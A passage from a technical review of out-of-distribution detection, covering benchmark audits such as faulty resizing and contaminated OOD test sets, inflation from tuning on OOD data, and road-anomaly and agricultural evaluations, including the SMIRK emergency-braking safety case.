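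The reply is effective against the claim that classifiers lack the information, but less so against the claim that a detector can't find that information unaided. Even with that encoder, the best of six standard scores performed well below the linear classifier. Balachandran found a similar gap in 19 held-out settings, where a classifier given the labels reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00 and no unsupervised detector matched it. On one standard pair, with CIFAR-100 as training data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the classifier given the labels was nearly perfect, while the best unsupervised detector scored below 0.65. Those networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so pretraining alone doesn't guarantee good detection on similar-looking images.

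The linear classifier's results are imperfect evidence for both sides. A curved boundary might separate features that a flat one can't, so the 5% isn't a true minimum. The classifier is also trained on the unmodified datasets, so it may use differences in sharpness or framing instead of content. Internet images used to pretrain an encoder probably include many of the objects labeled unfamiliar in the benchmark, so a good score may not carry over to objects that weren't in the pretraining data.

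### Where classifiers differ from generative models

In both families of detectors, the model often contains useful information that the score doesn't use. Wang and colleagues' white-noise test detected SVHN using the same Gaussian whose likelihood had failed to detect it, and a linear classifier finds differences in DINOv2's features that standard detectors miss. In both families, a better fit to the training data can also come with worse detection. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance of ResNet-50 features with the identity matrix, the fit to ImageNet got worse and OOD detection improved throughout. One would expect this if the inverse covariance, Σ⁻¹, gives too much weight to features that hardly vary and have little to do with novelty.

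Glow models rank images by smoothness in almost the same order whether they are trained on animals or on house numbers, but classifier scores have no such fixed order because the labels determine which cues matter. For example, many detectors easily detect most images in the Textures dataset, but Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores were no better than chance on its striped patterns. Perhaps stripes resemble cues that the classifier uses for some of its own classes.

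For the same reason, classifiers usually don't rank SVHN as more normal than CIFAR-10, and even a flow trained on classifier features ranks them correctly. The low-level difference between the two datasets gave pixel likelihoods an AUROC near zero, which was an obvious failure. The same difference tends to push a classifier's score in the desired direction, so the detector looks better at recognising unfamiliar content than it is. This flaw shows only when the test removes the difference in appearance, or when the unfamiliar image shares a cue with a known class, as the empty streets in UrbanCars do.

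## Audits of benchmark datasets and tuning protocols

Downsized versions of LSUN's scene photographs and of ImageNet used to be two of the most popular OOD test sets for CIFAR classifiers. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found that a faulty resizing procedure had left artificial noise in both. A detector could therefore pick out these images by their noise, without recognising what they showed.

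They demonstrated this with a score that measures only how smooth an image is. The total variation TV(x) is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixel values, and the score is its distance from the training average:

S(x) = |TV(x) − average TV of the training images|

If the training images average 100, a smooth house number at 40 scores 60, a noisy scene at 170 scores 70, and an ordinary photograph at 110 scores only 10. Tack and colleagues also built replacement test sets with a standard resizing function. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as training data.

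| Score | LSUN, faulty | LSUN, corrected | ImageNet, faulty | ImageNet, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | 0.957 | 0.441 | 0.905 | 0.528 |
| Rotation prediction | 0.892 | 0.777 | 0.905 | 0.832 |
| Rotation and translation prediction | 0.928 | 0.816 | 0.942 | 0.867 |
| CSI (no labels) | 0.975 | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.933 |
| MSP of an ordinary classifier | 0.907 | 0.875 | 0.883 | 0.874 |

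The prediction-based detectors train a network to recognise how an image has been rotated or shifted, and treat failures as signs of novelty. Tack and colleagues' method, CSI, learns features by contrasting images with rotated copies of themselves.

On the corrected sets, smoothness is close to useless for detection. The trained detectors also do worse but stay well above chance, so they were not relying on the noise alone. The detector that predicts rotations and translations beats MSP on both faulty sets but loses to it on both corrected ones.

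The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Tack and colleagues sampled new photographs for the corrected sets. Their ImageNet replacement comes from a 30-class subset, without the four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10. Some of the drop could therefore come from the change in content. Resizing the same photographs both ways would have shown how much.

A correctly processed dataset pair can still be unfair. Smoothness alone scores 0.859 on SVHN, which doesn't have the resizing fault, and 0.521 on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues left the faulty LSUN and Tiny ImageNet files out of OpenOOD but kept SVHN as a far-OOD set.

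### Familiar objects in OOD test sets

A benchmark's OOD test set can also contain images that are not OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K. They counted an image as OOD only if it contained no object from any of the thousand classes, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases.

| OOD test set | Share of images with a known object |
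|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from overlapping categories, such as hayfield in Places and hay in ImageNet. Others come from ImageNet objects that happen to appear in the images, such as the zebras among the striped images in Textures.

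OOD test images that contain ImageNet objects penalise good detectors. One photograph shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, with oranges, which are an ImageNet class, in the background. A strong transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, so the benchmark counted a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 misclassified the image as a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the benchmark counted a correct OOD detection.

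The effect on AUROC is easy to work out. If a share c of the supposed OOD images is really familiar, an ideal detector gets 1 on the rest and about 0.5 on the familiar ones:

highest expected AUROC = (1 − c) × 1 + c × 0.5 = 1 − c/2

That gives about 0.79 for SSB-hard and 0.70 for Places. Bitterwolf and colleagues also report that FPR@95, here the share of OOD images accepted, fell substantially once they removed the images with known objects, in some cases by more than half. It fell further for the Mahalanobis score than for MSP, so the labeling errors had hidden part of the difference between the two. On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's supposed mistakes were images that contained a known object.

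Their replacement, NINCO, has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and the three researchers checked every image themselves. The set remains hard even for their best detector, a pretrained transformer with the Mahalanobis score. It wrongly accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often labeled as sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which the classifier labeled as bagels.

### Wrong labels and shortcuts

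Contamination, where the benchmark marks a correct answer as wrong, usually makes a content-based detector look worse than it is. Low-level shortcuts have the opposite effect, because they let a detector get the right answer for reasons unrelated to content, even when every label is correct. Removing zebras from a set of texture images would correct the labels, but the remaining images would still be textures that fill the frame. NINCO's own images come from several sources, including wildlife, food and nursing-home collections, so clean labels don't guarantee matched appearance.

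The two faults can occur together and partly cancel. By the formula above, Textures has a ceiling of about 0.87. Removing four overlapping texture classes raises the ceiling to 0.90, with 20% of the remaining images still containing known objects. One detector in Dai and colleagues' comparison reached 0.97. To reach that score on the cleaner version, a detector must rank the images with known objects as more anomalous than ordinary ImageNet photographs at least 85% of the time. That ranking is reasonable if a close-up of stripes is hard to recognise as a zebra, but it isn't detection of unknown objects. A score above the contamination ceiling therefore suggests that something other than object novelty separates the sets.

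Bitterwolf and colleagues also propose 17 tests on simple synthetic images that a trivial rule could reject, such as entirely black, white or grey ones. They suggest counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of its images. With a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis score accepted all the black, white and grey images, while MSP accepted none. Mahalanobis and two related scores each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 models, although such scores were often among the best at detecting unfamiliar objects in natural photographs.

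### How the choice of pairs decides the winner

Even with sound images and labels, the ranking of detectors depends on which datasets the benchmark includes. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared MSP, Mahalanobis and ODIN on 16 dataset pairs, using the same network and training procedure. ODIN rescales the classifier's outputs and slightly alters each input before applying MSP. The researchers fixed the settings of ODIN and Mahalanobis without using OOD images. They also tested their own method, which is based on average distances to training examples.

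No method won on all 16 pairs. Mahalanobis came closest, beating MSP on 14 and ODIN on 12, though win counts don't show how large the margins were. The inconsistency was clearer when Tajwar and colleagues used only 10% of the training data. Mahalanobis then beat MSP on 7 of the same pairs and ODIN on only 3. They attribute the drop to the method's covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate.

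Two toy datasets show why the pair matters. Each contains two known classes in a plane, which a linear classifier separates perfectly.

In one example, the OOD points lie far from both the known points and the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier's confidence increases with distance from its boundary. If confidence at distance u is 1/(1 + e^−u), a known point at u = 3 gets 0.95 and an OOD point at u = 10 gets 0.99995. MSP therefore ranks every OOD point as more normal than every known point, for an AUROC of 0. Scoring points by their distance to the nearest training point detects every OOD point, for an AUROC of 1.

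In the other, the OOD points lie close to the boundary. At u = 0.5 the confidence is only 0.62, so MSP detects them all. But the known points are widely scattered, and a few stray ones lie next to the OOD points. Many known test points are therefore farther from their nearest training point than the OOD points are, so the distance score reaches only 0.325.

Both scores work as designed, and neither is better in general. An average over a benchmark therefore depends partly on how many of its datasets resemble each toy case. The toy example doesn't involve appearance, so a change in ranking between dataset pairs doesn't prove that a detector uses a low-level shortcut.

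### Near-OOD and far-OOD scores

OpenOOD's division into near and far sets shows some of this variation. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, ran a range of detectors on its CIFAR-100 and ImageNet test sets. The table gives the detectors' AUROCs, averaged over six network architectures for CIFAR-100 and eleven networks for ImageNet.

| Detector | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
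|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| KNN | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| ViM | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| VarRatio | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

ViM combines a classifier's outputs with its features, and Mahalanobis++ scales the features to equal length before measuring distances. VarRatio is Lee and Kang's own score. They chose the settings for KNN and ViM using the test sets, which favours those two methods.

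On ImageNet, all five detectors do much better on the far sets. The gain over MSP also comes mostly from those sets. ViM matches MSP on near-OOD images but leads by 6 points on far ones. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier results with a single ResNet-50, KNN trailed MSP by 5 points on the near sets (0.711 against 0.760) and led by 5 on the far sets (0.902 against 0.852). ASH, the best post-hoc detector in that comparison, scored 0.782 on the near sets and 0.957 on the far sets.

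Either a low-level shortcut or sensitivity to content would produce this pattern. A handwritten digit differs more from CIFAR-100's animals and household objects than a photograph of another animal does, so a purely semantic detector should also detect it more easily. Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet test sets into near and far by difficulty, so part of the gap there is true by definition. Contamination also widens the gap. By the formula above, an ideal detector would average about 0.90 on the near sets (SSB-hard and NINCO) and 0.95 on the far sets (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O), so wrong labels alone could account for around 5 points.

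MSP on CIFAR-100 is an exception to the pattern, scoring 0.78 on near sets and 0.75 on far ones. The far sets include MNIST and SVHN, whose low-level statistics differ greatly from CIFAR-100's, so this difference evidently doesn't always help a score computed from class probabilities. Finding out why a particular detector does better on far sets would require changing appearance while holding content fixed, as in the sketch and brightness experiments.

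### Fitting a detector to OOD data

Many detectors have a constant to set, and some train part of the score on OOD examples. Zhang and colleagues criticise tuning on the OOD images later used for testing. Using different images doesn't remove the problem if they resemble the test set. On CIFAR-100, training a classifier against outlier images raised AUROC on near sets from 0.803, the result for MSP without outliers, to 0.883, but on far sets only from 0.778 to 0.814. Zhang and colleagues point out that the training outliers resembled Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near sets.

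Lee and Kang measure how much of such a gain carries over to a new dataset. They compare two protocols that test on the same images.

1. Split the in-distribution validation images into halves A and B, and split each OOD dataset into a fitting half and a test half.
2. In the within-dataset protocol, fit the score on A and the fitting half of the OOD dataset under test.
3. In the held-out-dataset protocol, fit it on A and the fitting halves of all the other OOD datasets.
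4. Under both protocols, compute the AUROC for separating B from the test half.

Inflation is the difference between the two results, averaged over the OOD datasets:

inflation = average of (within-dataset AUROC − held-out-dataset AUROC)

Neither protocol fits and tests on the same images, so memorising individual images can't explain the difference.

VarRatio is the untuned reference. Let d_c be the squared Mahalanobis distance from an image's features to the mean of class c. The score is

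S(x) = log(min_c d_c) − log(Var_c d_c)

where Var_c is the variance of the distances over all classes. A familiar image should be close to one class and much farther from many others, so it should have a small minimum, a large variance and a low score. The formula has no constant to choose.

The table compares this reference with scores fitted to OOD data.

| What the experimenters fit | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, held out | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, held out |
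|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| One constant, on the tested dataset | 0.823 | 0.808 | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| Linear score on 13 summary measures | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.921 | 0.902 |
| Linear score on all features | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| Neural network on all features | 0.942 | 0.745 | 0.991 | 0.914 |

On CIFAR-100, the linear score on all features appears to improve AUROC by 14 points over the untuned reference, but on an unseen OOD dataset it is 6 points worse than the reference. On ImageNet, an apparent gain of 10 points shrinks to 2.5 on an unseen dataset.

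The effect is larger at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. At that threshold, the linear ImageNet score misses 5% of OOD images in the within-dataset test and 35% in the held-out test. On CIFAR-100, the miss rate rises from 26% to 80%.

### What the fitted score learned

Lee and Kang tested whether inflation grows with model size, as expected from ordinary overfitting. They kept the 13 summary measures as input and increased the number of fitted parameters from 13 to about 540,000. On ImageNet, inflation rose from 1.9 to only 3.6 points.

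The score's input mattered much more. Lee and Kang compared a score that used the list of an image's distances to all the classes with one that used the same distances sorted from smallest to largest, which removes the information about which classes are near. Sorting reduced inflation from 8.3 to 3.1 points on ImageNet and from 16.8 to 6.8 on CIFAR-100. With unsorted distances, a score can learn, for example, that the images in one OOD dataset tend to fall close to a few particular classes. This pattern identifies that dataset but may not help with another.

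For linear scores, they also derive how much separation is lost on a new dataset. Let Δ_t be the displacement from the average in-distribution features to the average features of OOD dataset t, and let θ_t be its angle to the average displacement of the other OOD datasets. Lengths are in units of the features' variation, which the derivation assumes to be the same in both groups. Then

lost separation = ‖Δ_t‖ × (1 − cos θ_t)

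If the displacement has length 3, a score fitted to this dataset reaches an AUROC of about 0.98. If cos θ_t is 0.4, close to the average Lee and Kang found for inputs that reveal class identity, a score fitted to the other datasets achieves a separation of only 1.2, or an AUROC of 0.80. If cos θ_t is 0.9, close to the average for inputs that hide class identity, the separation is 2.7 and the AUROC is 0.97. Across 274 combinations of ImageNet network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured inflation.

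Bitterwolf and colleagues' audit gives independent support, because they found known objects in about 40% of SSB-hard's images. The linear score's within-dataset AUROC averages 0.989 over five ImageNet test sets, including SSB-hard, so it must be at least 0.945 on SSB-hard even if it is perfect on the other four. To reach 0.945, the score has to rank the images with known objects as more anomalous than ImageNet's own test images more than 80% of the time. It has therefore learned to recognise SSB-hard's images whether or not they show anything unknown.

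Dataset identity can include content as well as low-level cues. A score could distinguish SVHN by its smoothness, tight framing or digits, and any of these would raise the within-dataset AUROC. Lee and Kang did not vary them separately, so inflation doesn't measure how much of a detector's performance comes from low-level statistics. The AUROC that remains on an unseen dataset is not all due to novelty either. MNIST and SVHN images both tend to compress to smaller files than CIFAR photographs, so a score trained to flag simple images on one could also work on the other.

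OpenOOD designates one dataset for validation, and researchers commonly use it to choose a single constant before testing on the others. Lee and Kang did this for a score that subtracts a multiple of the distance variance from the smallest distance. It caused almost no inflation, at −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. Tuning the constant also brought little benefit, with AUROCs of 0.894 and 0.807, compared with 0.891 and 0.808 for VarRatio.

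This result is reassuring about choosing one number on one dataset, but not about more flexible fitting. It is also flawed, as Lee and Kang acknowledge, because the designated datasets (OpenImage-O for ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100) are also among the test sets. The wider study covers only two benchmarks, and adding OOD datasets to the fit was still reducing inflation when Lee and Kang ran out of datasets. A much broader collection might therefore produce scores that transfer better.

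### Checks for a benchmark

These audits suggest that papers should report trivial baselines for every OOD dataset. A smoothness score takes a few lines of code and would have exposed the faulty LSUN images. Baselines based on file size or a linear separator test for other cues. A baseline near chance rules out only the cue it measures, and only in the direction tested. A benchmark therefore needs several baselines, each scored in both directions.

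Processing the in-distribution and OOD images the same way removes some low-level cues before testing. Both sets should start at similar resolutions and use the same resizing code and file format. A useful control is to apply the OOD set's processing to in-distribution images and check whether their anomaly scores rise. Drawing both sets from one collection, as ImageNet-OOD does, removes more of these cues. ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images in 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

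Label errors are more likely when OOD images come from the same source as the in-distribution data. Five of the sets that Bitterwolf and colleagues audited came from ImageNet-21K, and 20% to 53% of their images contained objects from in-distribution classes. They conclude that a clean and challenging set requires manual inspection, because an automatic filter would itself have to solve OOD detection. They also recommend publishing results for each OOD class, since an average can hide a class that a detector nearly always misses.

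Benchmarks also need harder in-distribution images. When Zhang and colleagues added altered photographs of known ImageNet classes to the in-distribution set, MSP's AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near sets and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far sets. A detector that treats any change in appearance as novelty can do well only if the benchmark leaves these images out.

Researchers should test any score fitted to OOD data on a dataset they did not use for fitting, including for choosing constants. The final average should therefore exclude the validation dataset. Holding out one dataset at a time may still be too lenient if several share a source or a processing step. A resizing artefact common to all of them would also improve the score's performance on the held-out dataset, so researchers should hold out the whole group together.

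## Evidence from driving, agriculture and other operational settings

Images from a car's camera rarely differ from the training data as much as house numbers differ from animals and vehicles. They are more likely to show an ordinary road with one unfamiliar object on it. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) tested how well detectors from image classification work on such scenes. They used a semantic segmentation network, which assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel. They trained it on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from European cities, and computed an anomaly score for each pixel.

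The unknown objects came from three sources. For the Static set, Blum and colleagues pasted cows, sofas, boats and other objects into Cityscapes photographs. For the Web set, they pasted in new objects from the internet every three months. The Lost & Found set contains real photographs of hazards on the road, taken with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. Pasting can leave traces, so the real photographs help identify methods that detect the editing instead of the object.

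### An object that covers 1% of the image

Suppose a whole-image score is the average of a value computed at every pixel, as bits per dimension is. Familiar scenes score 3.0 on average, with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 between scenes. An unknown object fills a share a of the image and raises the value at its own pixels by δ, so the score rises by aδ. If the scores with and without the object follow normal distributions with the same spread,

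AUROC = Φ(aδ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. With a = 0.01 and δ = 1, the score rises by 0.01 and the AUROC is 0.506, barely above chance. If the same change affects every pixel, as it may when the OOD images come from another dataset, the AUROC is 0.92. For the small object to reach 0.92, its pixels would have to rise by 100 instead of 1.

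Many image classifiers also average their features over all positions before the last layer, which dilutes the object's effect on their scores in the same way unless some feature responds very strongly to it. Real obstacles are often smaller than the one in this example. In RoadObstacle21, a set of road photographs from *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), the average obstacle covers 0.10% of the image.

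Scoring each pixel separately avoids the dilution but can produce many false alarms. An object covering 1% of a million-pixel image occupies 10,000 pixels. A detector that catches 95% of anomalous pixels at a false-positive rate of 5% flags 9,500 pixels of the object and 49,500 pixels of familiar road, buildings and sky. Only 16% of the flagged pixels belong to the object, even though the AUROC is 0.99 under the same normal assumption.

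For this reason, Blum and colleagues rank detectors by average precision. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and average precision summarises it over all detection rates. A random score gets an average precision equal to the share of anomalous pixels in the data. AUROC and average precision can give very different impressions of the same detector. *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) lists an AUROC of 0.955 and an average precision of 10% for MSP on RoadObstacle21, compared with 0.951 and 19.5% for the Mahalanobis score.

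### Pasted objects and real road hazards

The table gives Blum and colleagues' results in percent. The flow density comes from RealNVP flows trained on the segmentation network's features, and a pixel counts as anomalous only if its density is low at every layer used. FPR@95 here is the share of familiar pixels flagged when the threshold catches 95% of anomalous ones.

| Score | Average precision, Static | Web, March 2019 | Web, June 2019 | Lost & Found | FPR@95, Static | FPR@95, Lost & Found |
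|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| MSP | 12.9 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 1.8 | 39.8 | 44.8 |
| KNN | 44.0 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 3.5 | 20.2 | 30.0 |
| Flow density | 62.1 | 78.9 | 41.9 | 4.3 | 17.4 | 47.2 |
| Dirichlet | 31.3 | 27.7 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 84.6 | 47.4 |

The flow density scores very well on pasted objects but reaches only 4.3% average precision on real hazards. Part of this drop occurs because anomalous pixels are rarer in Lost & Found, which lowers average precision even for a random score. FPR@95 doesn't depend on how rare anomalous pixels are, and it also worsens sharply, from 17.4% to 47.2%. On real hazards, the flow density has no advantage over MSP by FPR@95.

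Between the March and June versions of the Web data, Blum and colleagues improved the editing by adding motion blur, depth blur and simulated overexposure and changing how they adjusted the objects' colours. The flow density's score fell by 37 points and KNN's by 14, while MSP's hardly changed. Blum and colleagues conclude that the feature-based scores are sensitive to visual appearance. The objects also changed between the two versions, so the editing may not account for the whole drop.

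The Dirichlet method had the highest average precision on Lost & Found. It retrains the network to give a distinctive response to outliers. Blum and colleagues used unlabelled regions of Cityscapes as the outliers. Retraining also worsened the segmentation of familiar objects, lowering the standard overlap measure from 80.3% to 70.5%.

Chan and colleagues extended the comparison to more varied scenes. Their RoadAnomaly21 has 100 web photographs from around the world, with animals, unusual vehicles and other unknown objects anywhere in the scene. RoadObstacle21 has 327 photographs of obstacles on the road ahead, including stuffed toys and tree stumps, and its evaluation covers only the road. The table gives average precision in percent. The values for a random score follow from the shares of anomalous pixels they report.

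| Score | Lost & Found, test | Fishyscapes Lost & Found, validation | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8 | 0.3 | 14.4 | 0.3 |
| MSP | 30.1 | 5.6 | 28.0 | 15.7 |
| ODIN | 51.0 | 15.5 | 33.1 | 21.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.0 | 32.9 | 20.0 | 20.9 |
| Flow density | 61.7 | 8.9 | 37.5 | 0.8 |
| Maximised entropy | 77.9 | 44.3 | 85.5 | 85.1 |

Mahalanobis clearly outperforms MSP on both Lost & Found sets, which come from the same camera setup as the training data. On the worldwide photographs, it does worse than MSP and only slightly better than chance. The flow density scores 61.7% on Lost & Found but 0.8% on RoadObstacle21, whose roads have more varied surfaces. Chan and colleagues explain that Mahalanobis and the flow density both rely on statistics of Cityscapes, so they perform worse when the scene changes. An unfamiliar road surface can then look as anomalous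 as an obstacle.

RoadObstacle21 contains 388 obstacles. To score detection by object rather than by pixel, Chan and colleagues counted an obstacle as found if the flagged area overlapped it by more than a quarter on their adjusted overlap measure. MSP missed 255 obstacles and flagged 1,494 false regions, or 4.6 per image. Mahalanobis missed 293, with 3.4 false regions per image. The flow density missed only 145 but flagged about 34 false regions per image. These figures are probably optimistic because Chan and colleagues chose each threshold using the test labels.

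Methods built for segmentation do much better. The best one in the comparison, maximised entropy, trains the network to be uncertain on outlier images. It missed 136 obstacles and flagged 151 false regions. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that its method raises average precision on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation set from 46.0% to 69.5%. Most of this gain is not visible in AUROC, which rises only from 0.936 to 0.960. MSP scored 5.6% average precision on the same set in 2021.

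### The same scores in both settings

Both benchmarks apply scoring formulas from image classification to segmentation networks, so neither tests the same trained detector on both a dataset pair and road scenes. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) comes closer by testing the same scores on whole images and on driving scenes. Its driving tests include StreetHazards, which has 1,500 simulated test images with 250 different anomalous objects, according to *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022).

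The paper reports that the largest logit works better than MSP in both settings, so an improvement found on whole images can carry over to small objects. Chan and colleagues found that detectors designed for image classification generalise poorly to road scenes. These findings can both hold, because one score can beat another on both tasks even if neither is good enough for road scenes.

An autoencoder baseline transferred less well. It compresses and reconstructs an image, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of novelty. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes such methods as successful in medical anomaly segmentation and product fault detection but ineffective in street scenes, where the errors did not distinguish anomalies well from ordinary parts of the scene.

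### The SMIRK emergency-braking system

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, used an autoencoder in a complete safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a defined use. SMIRK is an experimental system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. It works in four steps:

1. Radar reports an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds.
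2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder examines the part of the image inside the detected box. SMIRK rejects the detection if the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004.
4. If the remaining checks also succeed, the car brakes.

The autoencoder is meant to prevent ghost braking, or braking hard for something that isn't a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues tested it with five geometric shapes from the simulator's catalogue. They used cylinders during development, spheres and cones in the internal tests, and cubes and pyramids in the final verification.

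SMIRK rejected every shape in both rounds of testing. Borg and colleagues allowed false detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres. In verification, the pedestrian network alone had a rate of 0.21%, and adding the autoencoder reduced this to 0.015%.

However, the autoencoder also rejected real pedestrians. Within 80 metres, it removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones. The share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%. This was still below the permitted 7%, so Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

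Men account for 2,546 of the 2,762 lost detections, children for 203 and women for 13. The only man in the verification data is a construction worker, while the people in the development data wear casual, business-casual or business clothes. In the internal tests, where pedestrians wore clothes much like those in the development data, the autoencoder removed only 20 correct detections. The most likely explanation is that it treated the worker's clothing as an anomaly. The clothing is a covariate shift within a familiar class, and a construction worker could well be standing on a road.

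The system-level tests did not show this weakness. SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, four of which featured the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. Since SMIRK never accepts an object it has already rejected, a single wrong rejection could still prevent braking for the rest of an encounter.

Borg and colleagues claim safety only in the simulator, on rural roads in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They acknowledge that their non-pedestrian examples vary very little, and they call it an open question how to specify such examples when the data are simulated. The autoencoder's rejection of pyramids in this simulator is therefore little evidence that it would reject deer, rubbish bags or billboards showing people.

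### Cars, textures and flowers as outliers for apple leaves

In an agricultural test, Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on 8,527 photographs of apple leaves, divided among four diseases and a healthy class. The OOD images were cars, surface textures and flowers. Shah expected cars to be the easiest to detect and flowers, which look most like leaves, to be the hardest. The table gives AUROCs.

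| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy score, no retraining | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Training for uncertainty on outliers | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Training on outliers with the energy score | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra "unknown" class, trained on outliers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

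The energy score combines the sizes of all the logits, which the softmax discards. The last three methods used 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O as training outliers.

Cars were about as hard as flowers for most methods to detect, and MSP failed on both. So a dataset that looks far from the training data to a person may not be far from it for the classifier. Part of the reason may be that Shah varied the colour and blur of the training images, which teaches a network to ignore some low-level differences.

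Shah gives two AUROCs for MSP on flowers, 0.415 in the results table and 0.58 in the text. They add up to almost one, which suggests that one was computed with the sign of the score reversed. Both are close enough to chance that the conclusion is the same. The network's features contained much more information than MSP used, since the distance to the five nearest training images detected flowers with an AUROC of 0.81.

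The near-perfect results in the last row are harder to interpret. A network trained to separate apple leaves from web photographs may have learned what an apple leaf looks like, or may be using the colours and framing of the leaf photographs. A simple baseline that uses only colour would help distinguish these two explanations.

Of the three OOD sets, only flowers are a likely hazard for a disease classifier, because they occur in orchards. Shah names leaves from other crops and objects that block the view as realistic problems but didn't test them. The original collection includes rarer classes that Shah removed to simplify the task. Using them as OOD data would test for the more serious failure, not flagging a leaf with an unfamiliar disease, while keeping the source of the photographs the same.

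### Hazards that change the whole image

Fog, blur, overexposure and a failing sensor can affect most of an image at once. In the worked example, a score that was almost useless for the 1% object reached 0.92 when every pixel changed by the same amount. For these hazards, low-level statistics are a legitimate signal, and averaging over the image helps because it cancels out local variation.

While building SMIRK, Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. The results looked promising for large changes such as nightfall and heavy fog, but this is only an informal observation because they publish no detection rates for either. Geometric shapes changed the reconstruction error too little for the autoencoder to reject them, so they switched to the part of the image around the detected object. Blum and colleagues cite a similar success by Richter and Roy (2017), who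 used reconstruction error to recognise new environments in images from a robotic car.

Likelihood could also help detect these hazards. Noise tends to lower it, while blur and low contrast tend to raise it, so an alarm triggered only by low likelihood could catch a noisy sensor but would miss a foggy image. A monitor for camera conditions should therefore flag unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones, or measure smoothness, contrast and brightness directly.

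Even a reliable fog detector is useful only if it raises alarms when the perception system is likely to fail. A direct test would add fog of increasing density to the same scenes and measure both the anomaly score and the share of pedestrians missed. If the score rises long before any pedestrians are missed, the system will stop unnecessarily in light fog.

Object benchmarks treat such conditions differently. Blum and colleagues add artificial fog to familiar parts of some Static images, so a detector that flags fog loses points on those images. Chan and colleagues provide 85 images taken at night or in extreme weather but exclude them from their numerical results because the shift is so large. These choices make sense for testing how well a detector finds unknown objects, but the resulting scores don't measure how well it warns about bad conditions.

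The same distinction applies to medical imaging. In the brain-scan experiment by Schirrmeister and colleagues, the OOD images were different types of scan, so it tested the detection of changes in imaging conditions. An unfamiliar disease may alter only a small region of an otherwise ordinary scan, like an obstacle on a road. A detector that succeeds on one of these tasks would not necessarily succeed on the other.

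### From a far-OOD score to a safety claim

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021) tests two OOD detectors on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and discusses the findings in terms of safety for autonomous driving. It argues that driving in environments unlike the training data is a major hazard, so the safety process should require an OOD detector. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) makes the same argument. This argument is reasonable and doesn't depend on CIFAR-10, but results on CIFAR-10 can't show that a particular detector meets the requirement.

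To get from a high far-OOD score to the claim that a detector makes a vehicle safer, four things have to hold:

- The hazard changes the image in the same way as the test data.
- It changes a similar share of the image.
- A threshold chosen in advance works under real conditions.
- The system's response to an alarm reduces harm.

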